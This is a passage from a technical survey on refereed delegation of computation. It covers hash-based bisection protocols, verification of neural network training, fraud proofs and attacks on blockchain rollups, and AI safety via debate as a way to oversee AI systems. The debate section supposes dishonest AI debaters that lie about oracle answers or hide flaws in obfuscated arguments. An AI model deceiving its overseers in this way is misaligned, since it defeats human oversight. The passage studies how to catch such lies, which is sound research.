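The honest server always sends the hash of the true configuration. The search ends by finding a number m such that the servers agree on the hash after m steps and disagree on the hash after m + 1. The hash they agree on is therefore that of the true configuration after m steps, whatever configuration the dishonest server used.

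The honest server can prove the contents of the cells that the next step uses. The referee carries out that step and obtains the true hash after m + 1 steps, which matches the honest server's. The other server's hash differs, so the referee rejects that server.

The referee doesn't know which server's cells to trust, and this is the only place where the proof needs a collision-resistant hash function. If the dishonest server could prove a false content for a cell, the true and false proofs would start with the same hash at the root and end with different contents at the cell, so somewhere along the path two different inputs would have the same hash. The dishonest server would then have found a collision, which collision resistance rules out for any server of limited computing power. If the servers send the same final hash but different answers, the referee has them prove the content of the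 cell that holds the answer, and the same reasoning applies.

The referee uses randomness only to choose the hash function. The proof holds for any kind of step that the referee can repeat, including a query to an oracle.

### Implementations

Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs on x86 processors and tested it on commercial clouds. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out in *VerSum* (2014) that a Quin server must run the whole program again if its input changes even slightly. Quin is therefore poorly suited to a log that keeps growing, such as Bitcoin's record of transactions.

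VerSum instead treats a computation as a series of function calls without side effects, which lets servers reuse the records of earlier calls. Suppose a function doubles the result of another call. If the servers agree that this result was 11 but disagree about the next record, the client can settle the dispute by computing 22. For 14 gigabytes of Bitcoin data with 30 million transactions, a server stored about 365 gigabytes of hashed data structures and could answer 4,000 queries per second about which transactions were still unspent.

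### Competing servers without cryptography

Kol and Raz settle disputes without a hash function by combining GKR with the one-round game. In GKR, the prover must reply before it learns the next challenge, so the protocol takes many rounds. With two servers, the referee can send all its questions at once and hide each challenge from the server that could exploit it.

In the earlier GKR example, the prover claimed that the input's extension, restricted to the line through (3, 2) and (4, 6), was 4t² + 23t + 14. It learned only afterwards that the verifier would check the point (5, 10) on that line. The referee could instead send the line to one server and the point to the other in the same round. Kol and Raz replace the line with a curve that also passes through a random point, so that the server with the point learns nothing about where the curve came from. They hide the sumcheck challenges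 in a similar way.

The referee checks the replies from the input layer up to the output:

1. It computes one value of the input's extension itself and compares it with the polynomial from the server that received the curve.
2. If the two match, the polynomial is almost certainly correct, and the referee uses it to check the next one.
3. At the first mismatch, it concludes that the sender of that polynomial is dishonest and accepts the other server's answer.

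Only the first wrong polynomial matters, so the probability of error doesn't grow with the circuit's depth. It is at most 1/log(size), or about 5 percent for a circuit of size one million, and repetition reduces it further. The servers exchange about D bits, up to a factor of a power of log(size), so the protocol suits shallow circuits. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum independently found a similar one-round protocol in 2012.

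For deep circuits, using more rounds reduces communication. With r rounds, the parties exchange about D^(1/r) bits, again up to a power of log(size). The referee uses the first r − 1 rounds to narrow the dispute to a few layers, with a search like bisection that divides the layers into more than two parts, and then applies the one-round protocol to the layers that remain. For a circuit with a million layers, the one-round protocol involves all of them. With two rounds, the referee asks about roughly 2,000 layers per round, and with three rounds about 200.

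With enough rounds, the communication is polylogarithmic regardless of depth. Two competing servers can therefore enable a near-linear-time referee to decide any problem in P without cryptographic assumptions. Whether a single prover can do the same is still an open question.

The memory obstacle doesn't apply here because each server sees only its own questions. A server must give the same reply in all conversations that look the same to it, so a machine can't find the server's best strategy by going through the conversations one at a time.

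### Disputes over neural networks

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the hash-based protocol to the training and use of neural networks. Training consists of many steps, each of which slightly changes the network's parameters. Hashing all the parameters after every step would be slow, since one hash of a model with eight billion parameters takes about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip.

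The servers therefore save only some checkpoints, for example 20 over the whole run. If they disagree, the referee finds the first checkpoint that differs. The servers rerun the steps between the previous checkpoint and that one, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat this until they reach a single training step. The reruns add up to less than 6 percent of the original training. Because there are so few hashes, the servers send them all at once instead of bisecting.

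Even a single training step can be too large for the referee to run, since it may need many gigabytes of data. The referee therefore compares hashes of the inputs and outputs of the step's individual operations, such as matrix multiplications, and looks for the first difference. Each checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree over these records, so a server can't change them during the dispute. If the servers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, a Merkle proof resolves the dispute. The referee runs the operation only if they disagree about its output, and this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

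The protocol assumes that honest servers get identical results, but ordinary floating-point arithmetic doesn't guarantee this. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217 and the computer rounds it down both times. Adding the two ones first gives 16,777,218. Different GPUs add long lists of numbers in different orders, so two honest servers can disagree, and the referee would then reject one of them.

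To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of operations. In a matrix product, a GPU can still compute many entries in parallel, but it adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order. The table shows how much longer RepOps takes than the standard operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
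| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

Training the one-billion-parameter model on two A100 servers would thus take about 3.3 times as much computing as training it once without checks. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself.

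These measurements used 32-bit numbers and one GPU per server, whereas large models are trained on many GPUs, often with less precise numbers. Splitting the work among GPUs adds more sums whose order the servers would have to fix, and Arun and colleagues leave this to future work.

Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh proposed another remedy in 2024. The servers compute with 64-bit numbers, round the results to 32 bits and record the rounding decisions in close cases. Training GPT-2 this way takes only 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, but each training step of the 1.5-billion-parameter version adds 18 megabytes of records. Arun and colleagues object that rounding errors are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits.

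### When both servers are dishonest

If both servers return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, and the client accepts it. This can happen without collusion, for example when two honest operators run the same faulty software. If both servers are dishonest but give different answers, the referee rejects one and may accept the other's wrong answer.

Adding servers makes it more likely that at least one is honest. Suppose each server is dishonest with probability 10 percent, independently of the others. Two servers are both dishonest 1 percent of the time, and five are all dishonest 0.001 percent of the time. A majority vote among five would fail about 0.9 percent of the time if the dishonest servers gave the same answer. Servers that give the same answer can act as one, so the referee needs to settle at most k − 1 disputes when there are k different answers.

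But five servers cost five times as much as one, and they may not be independent. If their operators all rent machines in the same data centre, a single intruder could compromise all of them.

Rewards can make collusion less attractive. Suppose a server earns 10 for an answer that costs 6 to compute. Two servers that agree on a made-up answer each keep 10 instead of 4. If the loser of a dispute must pay the winner 20, either server can do better by secretly computing the right answer, which leaves it with 10 + 20 − 6 = 24. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) uses smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money, to give two clouds this kind of incentive to betray each other. A smart contract can also be the referee, as in the two-server and n-server protocols of *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts*.

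The payment scheme in Kong's *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) leads two self-interested provers to answer honestly without the verifier checking anything. The verifier only needs to be able to do a computation whose time and memory are logarithmic in T and S. The provers do about log S times as much work as the plain computation requires.

Such schemes assume that each server's operator seeks its own profit. If one company secretly owns both servers, a payment from the loser to the winner costs the company nothing.

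## Fraud proofs in blockchain rollups

Refereed delegation protects billions of dollars on Ethereum. Every computer on this blockchain repeats every transaction, which makes computation there slow and expensive. A rollup runs its transactions on separate machines and posts a hash of the result on Ethereum. In an optimistic rollup, Ethereum accepts the result unless someone disputes it within a set period, usually about a week. Anyone who repeats the computation and finds an error can start a dispute, called a fraud proof, with a smart contract on Ethereum as the weak referee.

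A false result could credit an attacker with other users' money, which the attacker could then withdraw to Ethereum. In spring 2026, the two largest rollups, Arbitrum One and Base, held just over $16 billion and about $12 billion respectively, according to L2BEAT figures in The Defiant's *Base announces Azul upgrade*.

### One dispute, step by step

*Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) proposed a system in which each program has a list of managers who run it off the main chain. If all the managers sign the same result, the chain accepts it at once. Otherwise, one manager can lock up a deposit and post an assertion that a certain number of steps leads from one state to another. The other managers then have a fixed time to challenge the assertion, and a challenger must also lock up a deposit.

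The two sides then bisect the computation as in the previous section, except that only the asserter posts midpoints and the challenger chooses which half to dispute. In the earlier example, the machine that replaces x with x² + 1 modulo 101 gets from 1 to 55 in eight steps. An asserter that claims 96 might post 71 after four steps, 66 after six and 93 after five. Of these midpoints, only 66 is false, so the challenger narrows the dispute to the sixth step. The asserter loses because it can't prove that one step leads from 93 to 66.

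The parties post only hashes of the virtual machine's state, and the main chain checks only the disputed step. Kalodner and colleagues designed the machine so that the proof for this step has a constant size, however large the program is.

The winner recovers its deposit and takes half of the loser's. The other half goes to the main chain's operators, so an attacker who acts as both asserter and challenger still loses money. The chain discards the assertion even if the asserter wins, and the asserter has to post it again. Without this rule, an attacker could get a false assertion accepted by challenging it under another name and losing on purpose.

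### Attackers with many names

The theory of refereed delegation assumes that the honest server's messages always reach the referee. On a public blockchain, an attacker may be able to keep honest parties' transactions off the chain for a while. The attacker can also join under as many identities as it can fund.

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the version of Arbitrum launched in 2020 dealt with these problems. Each side of a dispute had a chess clock that ran during its turn, and a side lost if its clock ran out. Each clock started with one challenge period, which had to cover the several hours an honest party needs for its moves plus the longest time an attacker might block them, conservatively estimated at about a week. One dispute could therefore last two challenge periods.

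Each party could take part in only one dispute at a time, which made long delays possible. Suppose an attacker controls ten parties, each with its own deposit. One posts a false result, and the other nine back the true one. If the attacker can also control the order of transactions, the nine can challenge the false result one after another, each losing as slowly as possible, before any honest party gets a turn. With N deposits, an attacker can cause a delay of about 2N challenge periods, or roughly 20 weeks for ten deposits.

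A party can back the true result and still lose, because it has committed only to the final state. For example, it can correctly claim that the machine reaches 55 but report a false midpoint, such as 70 after four steps, and then have to defend a false step. Honest parties therefore couldn't rely on a stranger who backed the right answer, and each had to put up its own deposit.

Running all disputes at once would have avoided the delay, but ten honest parties facing ten attackers might have had to fight 100 disputes. Arbitrum instead limited participation to a little over ten parties with established reputations.

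### One claim for all honest parties

BoLD, the protocol that replaced this system, went live on February 12, 2025. It requires each party to commit to the whole history of the computation, using a Merkle tree with one leaf per intermediate state. The root of the tree is the hash of two smaller roots, one for each half of the history. To bisect a claim, a party reveals these two roots, and no one can feasibly find a different pair that matches the hash already posted.

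Once someone has posted the true history, no one can defend it badly, and any honest party can make the next move, even if whoever posted it has disappeared or was secretly working for the attacker. The honest side needs only one stake on the main claim, and all disputes can run at the same time. The limit of two challenge periods is about 13 days, based on the 6.4-day period given in Arbitrum's *BoLD* documentation, however many identities the attacker uses.

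To commit to the whole history of a computation of 2^55 steps, a party would have to hash more than 10^16 states. BoLD reduces this work by using levels. With two levels, the parties first hash only every 2^25th state, which takes about a billion hashes. When they have narrowed the dispute to one stretch of about 34 million steps, they commit to every state within it. The version Alvarez and colleagues implemented has three levels.

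However, each level requires new stakes, so an attacker that spends more can force the honest side to spend more. Alvarez and colleagues show that realistic settings can make the attacker spend ten times as much on stakes and fees as its opponents. An attacker with $10 million could then force the honest parties to put up $1 million. They would get the money back after winning, but they would need it during the dispute.

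BoLD also relies on every step having exactly one correct result. If honest parties could reach slightly different states, as different GPUs do when they round numbers, they would post rival histories and the contract would reject all but one. Experience with rollups therefore can't show how well such protocols work when honest parties disagree about the result of a step.

### Tournaments

Cartesi, another rollup project, published *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) before BoLD. In its protocol, parties also commit to whole histories, but rival claims meet in pairs in a knockout tournament. Against 1,000 false claims, the true one has to win at most ten matches, while in BoLD the honest side's transaction fees may grow in proportion to the number of false claims. The disadvantage is that each round takes time.

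Alvarez and colleagues compared the two, assuming a challenge period of one week and no blocked transactions.

| False claims in each tournament | Levels | Cartesi | BoLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| 8 | 2 | 16 weeks | 1 week |
| 4 | 3 | 27 weeks | 1 week |

The delays multiply because each match at one level can require a full tournament at the next. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that either of the longer attacks would take fewer than 80 stakes. They work for Offchain Labs, which developed BoLD, and they had to fill in details of the multi-level tournament themselves.

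Cartesi's later design, *Dave* (2024), is meant to settle disputes within two to five challenge periods without high bonds. The delay and the honest side's costs grow only with the logarithm of what the attacker spends. In *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), an honest party uses its winnings from one round to pay the deposits for the next. If the number of disputes doubles each round, the honest party can defeat about 1,000 opponents in ten rounds without putting up more of its own money.

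### What a dispute costs on Optimism

Optimism makes the OP Stack, software that many rollups share. Anyone can post or challenge a result, according to Optimism's *Fault proofs* documentation. L2BEAT, a site that monitors rollups, notes that a participant may have to fight several disputes at once. As in BoLD, honest parties can continue each other's work. Supporters and opponents of the posted result take turns, and each side has 3.5 days on its clock. The first 30 levels of bisection narrow the dispute to one block of transactions, and the rest narrow it to a single instruction in that block's execution.

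Every move requires a bond in ETH, Ethereum's currency. According to Optimism's *Fault proofs reference*, the standard bond is 0.08 ETH at the top level and rises by about 9.5 percent per level, reaching 60 ETH at level 73, the deepest. In a dispute that reaches level 73, the challengers post about 361 ETH and the defenders about 330. At the price of $1,786 per ETH listed in CoinLab's *Ethereum layer 2 rollups*, the challengers need about $645,000.

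If the attacker starts ten such disputes at once, the challengers may need more than $6 million. Whoever counters a false claim collects its bond, but only about a week after the game ends, which is too late to fund the other disputes.

### Deadlines and watchers

All these systems accept a false result if nobody challenges it in time. An audit finding published by Cantina shows how this could happen even with a challenger running. If the operator of a new OP Stack chain entered a starting point in an outdated format, the standard challenger software would reject it as invalid and never join the game. A false claim would then be accepted, and its author could withdraw other people's money. The official setup tool calculates the correct starting point, so the mistake is unlikely.

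An honest challenger also has to get its transactions onto the main chain. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) studies attackers who bribe Ethereum's block producers to leave those transactions out. During BoLD's challenge period of roughly a week, Ethereum produces about 50,000 blocks, and an honest party needs to post at most around 60 transactions. An attacker trying to steal about $10 billion could offer up to $200,000 per block before the bribes exceeded the amount stolen. Optimism guarantees at least three hours to answer a move made just before the clock runs out, but this wouldn't help if the attacker could keep the answer off the chain for longer.

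Paying watchers is difficult because their rewards come from liars' deposits. If the threat of a challenge deters all lies, watchers earn nothing from disputes. Each watcher may then avoid the cost of checking by relying on the others, a problem Kalodner and colleagues call the verifier's dilemma. Base's *Bond Incentives* acknowledges that its rules include no separate payment for running a challenger or tying up money, and assumes that the bonds are enough.

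Paying for every check creates another problem, because one watcher can pose as several. Suppose checking costs 1, and when m names report having checked, each receives 4.5/2^m. Two independent watchers receive 1.125 each, a profit of 0.125. But one watcher using two names receives 2.25 for a single check, a profit of 1.25. A newcomer would then receive about 0.56, less than the cost of checking, and so stays away. The system appears to have two watchers but has only one. Kalodner and colleagues prove that this outcome can persist under every reward rule in a broad class, including rules meant to discourage multiple names.

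### Bugs and guardians

Optimism opened its disputes to everyone on June 10, 2024, according to Hacken's *Fault Proofs 101*. The Optimism Foundation's proposal for the change, *Protocol Upgrade #7*, kept a guardian who could override the outcome. In a July audit of six contracts with 1,847 lines of code, Code4rena (2024) found 16 vulnerabilities, five of high severity.

By August 17, the Optimism Foundation had switched back to a system in which only a trusted party could post results, according to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024). The developers planned to install the fixes on September 10. OP Labs' *Upgrade Proposal #10* explains that the guardian puts safety ahead of keeping the system running, and may pause withdrawals.

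Optimism later fixed two more flaws. *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* explains that Optimism assumes the system has bugs and therefore also relies on monitoring, a delay before results take effect and the power to cancel individual games. The mathematical guarantee that one honest party is enough applies only if the code is correct, so users also depend on the people who can intervene when it isn't. Since audits uncovered the 2024 flaws, this history is better evidence about software errors than about how well the game would withstand a well-funded attacker.

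### The move towards validity proofs

In 2026, all three major projects began to add validity proofs, the short cryptographic arguments described earlier, which show that a result is correct without waiting for a challenge. They did so mainly because withdrawals take a week. Optimism (2026) announced in February that validity proofs would become standard on the OP Stack, citing custodians and traders whose money is locked up during that time.

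The cost of disputes is another reason. Base's *Proof System* warns that under the interactive system, a false result can become final if challengers can't afford to fight every dispute. A single validity proof can settle a dispute without a long series of bonds.

Base replaced its interactive disputes on May 28, 2026 (Bankless, *Base Deploys Its Azul Upgrade on Mainnet*, 2026). Normally, a secure enclave, an isolated environment on a cloud server, now repeats the computation and signs the result. Anyone can add a validity proof to support the result, or use one to overturn it and collect the bond. Base (2026) describes this as a step towards relying entirely on validity proofs, with almost instant withdrawals.

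Arbitrum plans to keep its fraud-proof protocol, BoLD, as a fallback if it adopts validity proofs. In a post from the second half of 2026, Arbitrum reported that its software could generate validity proofs for real blocks. Under the proposed system, a result would become final within hours if it had both a valid proof and a committee's approval. If no proof arrived, the ordinary challenge period would apply. Arbitrum One will adopt the system only if its token holders vote for it.

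Optimism is keeping interactive disputes for now. Its *Upgrade 20*, which the developers expected to install in September 2026 if voters approved it, introduces a new version of the bisection game. Optimism has also specified a game in which a validity proof settles the dispute, though someone must still act before a deadline. *ZK Dispute Game Migration* tells operators to have an honest, funded proposer, prover and challenger running before they switch to this game, but the contracts don't enforce this. *ZK Dispute Game* also assumes that the proof system is sound and that the guardian acts honestly and in time.

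An error in the proof system could cause a false result to be accepted even when an honest challenger is watching. Base therefore allows withdrawals after one day only if the enclave and a validity proof support the same result. If only one of them supports it, the wait is still seven days, so others have time to check and dispute the result.

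## What carries over to debate before an oracle judge

A rollup's contract settles a dispute by executing one instruction. Debate is similar, except that the disputed step may be a question that only a person can answer. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the verifier asks a few questions of an oracle that represents human judgement.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) and showed that it can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Any such problem can take the form "there is an x1 such that for every y1 there is an x2 such that for every y2, and so on, a certain formula holds". One debater chooses the x's and the other the y's, and the verifier evaluates the formula at the end. If the formula contains oracle queries, the verifier makes them, so the result relativizes, unlike IP = PSPACE.

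Refereed games with as many rounds as a debate can decide all of EXP, because the referee can hide one prover's questions from the other. In a debate, both sides read every message, so a machine with polynomial memory can find the winner by going through the possible conversations.

The 2018 model gives both debaters unlimited computing power, and an honest debater may need it. A debate with 100 yes-or-no moves can go 2^100 ways, and finding the best next move may mean searching most of them.

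### The doubly efficient model

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues required the honest side to be efficient. Prover A claims that the answer to a question x is yes, and prover B disputes this. Both provers and the verifier V can query the oracle O. A protocol specifies an honest strategy for each prover and must meet two conditions, for some c above 1/2 and s below 1/2:

- Completeness: if the answer is yes and A is honest, V accepts with probability at least c, whatever B does.
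- Soundness: if the answer is no and B is honest, V accepts with probability at most s, whatever A does.

The honest strategies run in polynomial time, but the opponent may have unlimited computing power. V should run in time linear in the query length and at most linear in n. Ideally, V makes only a constant number of queries.

A single-prover proof has no one to attack a true claim, but in debate B may attack it, so completeness, like soundness, has to hold against every opponent. Both conditions assume that the prover on the correct side follows its honest strategy.

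During training, a prover queries the oracle O by predicting what a person would say, while V, the verifier, queries it by asking a person. Each debate therefore needs as many human judgements as V makes queries. After training, nobody asks a person, and the user trusts A's answer unless B points out a flaw.

### Halving the computation

The simplest protocol is for a machine M that runs for T steps with S bits of memory and may query the oracle. Debater A claims that M goes from its starting configuration to an accepting one.

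The two sides bisect the run as in an Arbitrum dispute. In each round, A names the midpoint and B chooses which half to contest. After about log T rounds, a single step remains. V carries out that step, querying the oracle if the step requires it, and accepts if the result matches A's claim.

If the original claim is true, an honest A names only true configurations, so B never has a false half to choose. If the claim is false, at least one half is false in every round, and an honest B finds it by running M from the start of each half. The protocol makes no errors, so c is 1 and s is 0.

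A needs to run M only once. B runs it for at most T steps in the first round, and this limit halves with each later round, so B runs it for fewer than 2T steps in total. Keeping track of the machine's head adds a factor of log T, so both provers take O(T log T) time. V reads about log T configurations of S bits each, which takes O(S log T) time, and makes at most one query.

The protocol's verifier needs time proportional to S, whereas the verifiers in the known single-prover protocols for low-memory computations need time proportional to S². Refereed delegation reduces the verifier's time further by sending hashes instead of configurations, but an opponent with unlimited computing power could find two configurations with the same hash.

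The same proof works for any oracle O, because the parties query O only on strings that M writes down, and V only has to repeat one of M's steps.

### The parity of 1,024 answers

Parity, which a single prover can't prove with few queries, is easy to debate. If M queries 1,024 strings in order and keeps the running parity of the answers, its configuration is a counter and one extra bit.

Suppose the oracle answers 1 only to strings 100 and 900, so the parity is even, but A claims that it is odd. To support this claim, A pretends that the answer to string 700 is also 1. A states the true parity after 512 answers, so B contests the second half. After 768 answers, A has to state a false parity, and B contests the stretch from 512 to 768. The next midpoints are 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. After ten rounds, A's remaining claim is that the answer to string 700 is 1. V queries that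 string, gets 0 and rejects.

With a single prover, V would need at least 342 queries. The impossibility proof relies on a prover that misreports one answer without V knowing which. Here B knows, because it has worked out all 1,024 answers itself. Going through every answer is still necessary, but B does it instead of V.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts every bit the verifier reads, including bits of the provers' messages. For this parity, A can write the value of every gate in a circuit of 1,023 gates that each compute the parity of two bits. B names a faulty gate in 10 bits, and V reads those bits, the gate's value and its two inputs, for a total of 13 bits.

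Hardly any improvement is possible. A verifier that reads 10 bits, choosing each position based on the earlier bits, can look at no more than 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different positions across all possible runs. All 1,024 answers matter, so V must read at least 11 bits. For any circuit, the same method takes about log(size) + 3 bits.

The parity debate assumes that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a protocol for judges whose answers vary. It requires a number K such that changing the probability of each answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. V then needs on the order of K² answers from the judge. For the parity of 1,024 answers, K is about 1,024, so V would need more than a million answers, compared with 1,024 if it asked every question once. With the constants in the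 published protocol, V needs about 20 million answers even for K = 1. The theorem shows that this number doesn't grow with T, but it is far from practical.

### Sorting the techniques

The table shows which techniques for checking ordinary computations still work in a debate about a computation that queries an arbitrary oracle.

| Technique | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Yes | V repeats only one step, which may be an oracle query |
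| Commitment to a transcript | With changes | Hashes don't bind a prover with unlimited computing power, so V questions separate copies of the prover |
| Sumcheck | No | V needs the oracle's extension at a random point |
| GKR | No | V needs such a value for every layer with gates that query the oracle |
| Feige and Kilian's round reduction | No | The referee has to check polynomials that encode the computation |
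| Batch proofs and proofs of proximity | Only for robust computations | V reads few answers, so it can miss a lie that needs only one false answer |
| Cryptographic arguments | In part | They can fix a list of answers but can't show that the oracle gave them |
| Bonds and deadlines | As practical lessons only | The proofs don't use them |

Commitment carries over in a form called cross-examination. A writes out the whole transcript of the computation, B names one faulty step, and V reads only the entries that this step uses. Alternatively, the parties can question a second copy of A that can't communicate with the first, such as the same language model with the earlier messages removed from its context. The copy doesn't know what A has said, so it can't adapt its answer to protect a lie, but this works only if V controls what the copies see. V's time is then about l log T, where l is the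 query length, however much memory the computation uses.

Feige and Kilian reduced the number of rounds with algebraic techniques that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as non-relativizing, so their method does not carry over to debate before an oracle judge. Cross-examination also makes up for much of this loss, because one message from each side is enough if A can write out the transcript.

Cryptographic arguments can still show that a hashed list of oracle answers leads to the claimed output, but not that the answers are correct. Chen and colleagues solve this by assuming that the computation is robust or that the oracle is low-degree. In a debate, B can point to a false answer, and V can check it with one query. Combining a cryptographic argument with debate in this way is sound only if the provers can't find hash collisions.

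Bonds roughly correspond to the training setup, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. Rollups also show that an honest challenger needs a chance to respond and a reason to keep looking for errors when there are hardly any to find.

### When the honest side can't find the flaw

In delegation, the client supplies a program, and an honest opponent can run it. A question such as whether a research plan is sound doesn't come with a program, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let A propose an argument along with its answer. M is then an instruction such as "check that every step of this argument is clearly correct".

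The theorem applies only if a person with enough time could check the whole argument. Debate can replace a million human judgements with a few, but A must first write an argument with a million checkable steps. For a large software change, A would have to explain in advance how and why every part works.

The honest side must also predict the judge accurately. If A predicts each of 1,024 answers correctly 99.9 percent of the time, its transcript is free of errors only 36 percent of the time. When there is an error, an opponent that predicts better can point to it and win, even if A's conclusion is correct.

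In the 2018 version, A divides a claim into smaller claims, B chooses one to contest, and they repeat the process on that one, so A doesn't have to write out the whole argument. But B may be unable to tell which of the smaller claims is false. Beth Barnes named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

Suppose A claims that a number is prime, although it is the product of two 1,024-bit primes. A divides the possible factors into intervals and claims for each interval that it contains no factor. Both sides can use a fast primality test to see that the number is not prime, so B knows that one of these claims is false. B would have to factor the number to find out which, and no publicly known method can do this in a reasonable time.

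The doubly efficient model rules out this argument because no honest prover could search all the intervals, which would take up to about 2^1024 steps. If M is the fast test instead, B can run it and win.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), B instead assigns a probability to each smaller claim, and A must find one that is too high or too low. If one of q claims is false and neither side can tell which, B can give each a 1/q chance of being false, and A gains very little by challenging any of them. An honest A may lose unless its argument tolerates small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. The original definition of this condition caused an error in the main theorem, which a later revision corrected.

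Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol to other safety researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a reply, Barnes praised the technical work but agreed with Brown-Cohen and Irving that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.

The guarantee for an honest B holds only on average over many questions. Li, Xun and colleagues (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, 2026) found a protocol that works for each question. A gives an answer for every smaller claim. B wins at once if it can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers. Otherwise, B picks a claim at random, with probabilities designed to catch errors, and the debate continues on that claim.

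For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and A says that 66 do. If the claim is false, A must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so a random choice among them finds an error about a quarter of the time. With three such levels, B catches a lie in about one debate in 60. Over 300 debates, each with one human judgement, the chance that B never catches the lie is less than 1 percent. The full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom level.

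Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without knowing more about the judge. For the parity of 1,024 answers, B and the judge together need at least 1,004 queries to be right 99 percent of the time. The ten-round debate is consistent with this bound because B makes over a thousand queries so that V can make one.

Debate's advantage for fragile computations therefore depends on an honest opponent that can work out nearly all the answers itself. Without one, debate also needs computations that tolerate errors. Li and colleagues show that their condition, when applied to one step of a debate, includes the robustness condition for single-prover proofs as a special case.

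Another single-prover approach may appear at ITCS 2027, a theoretical computer science conference. The conference has accepted *Aligning prover incentives by hiding the problem statement* by Nathan Sheffield, Ryan Williams and Zoe Xi (also a co-author of *How to Avoid Debate*). The paper's title suggests a way to make honesty worthwhile for a prover that doesn't know the full question, but it isn't clear from the title whether the method works with an oracle.
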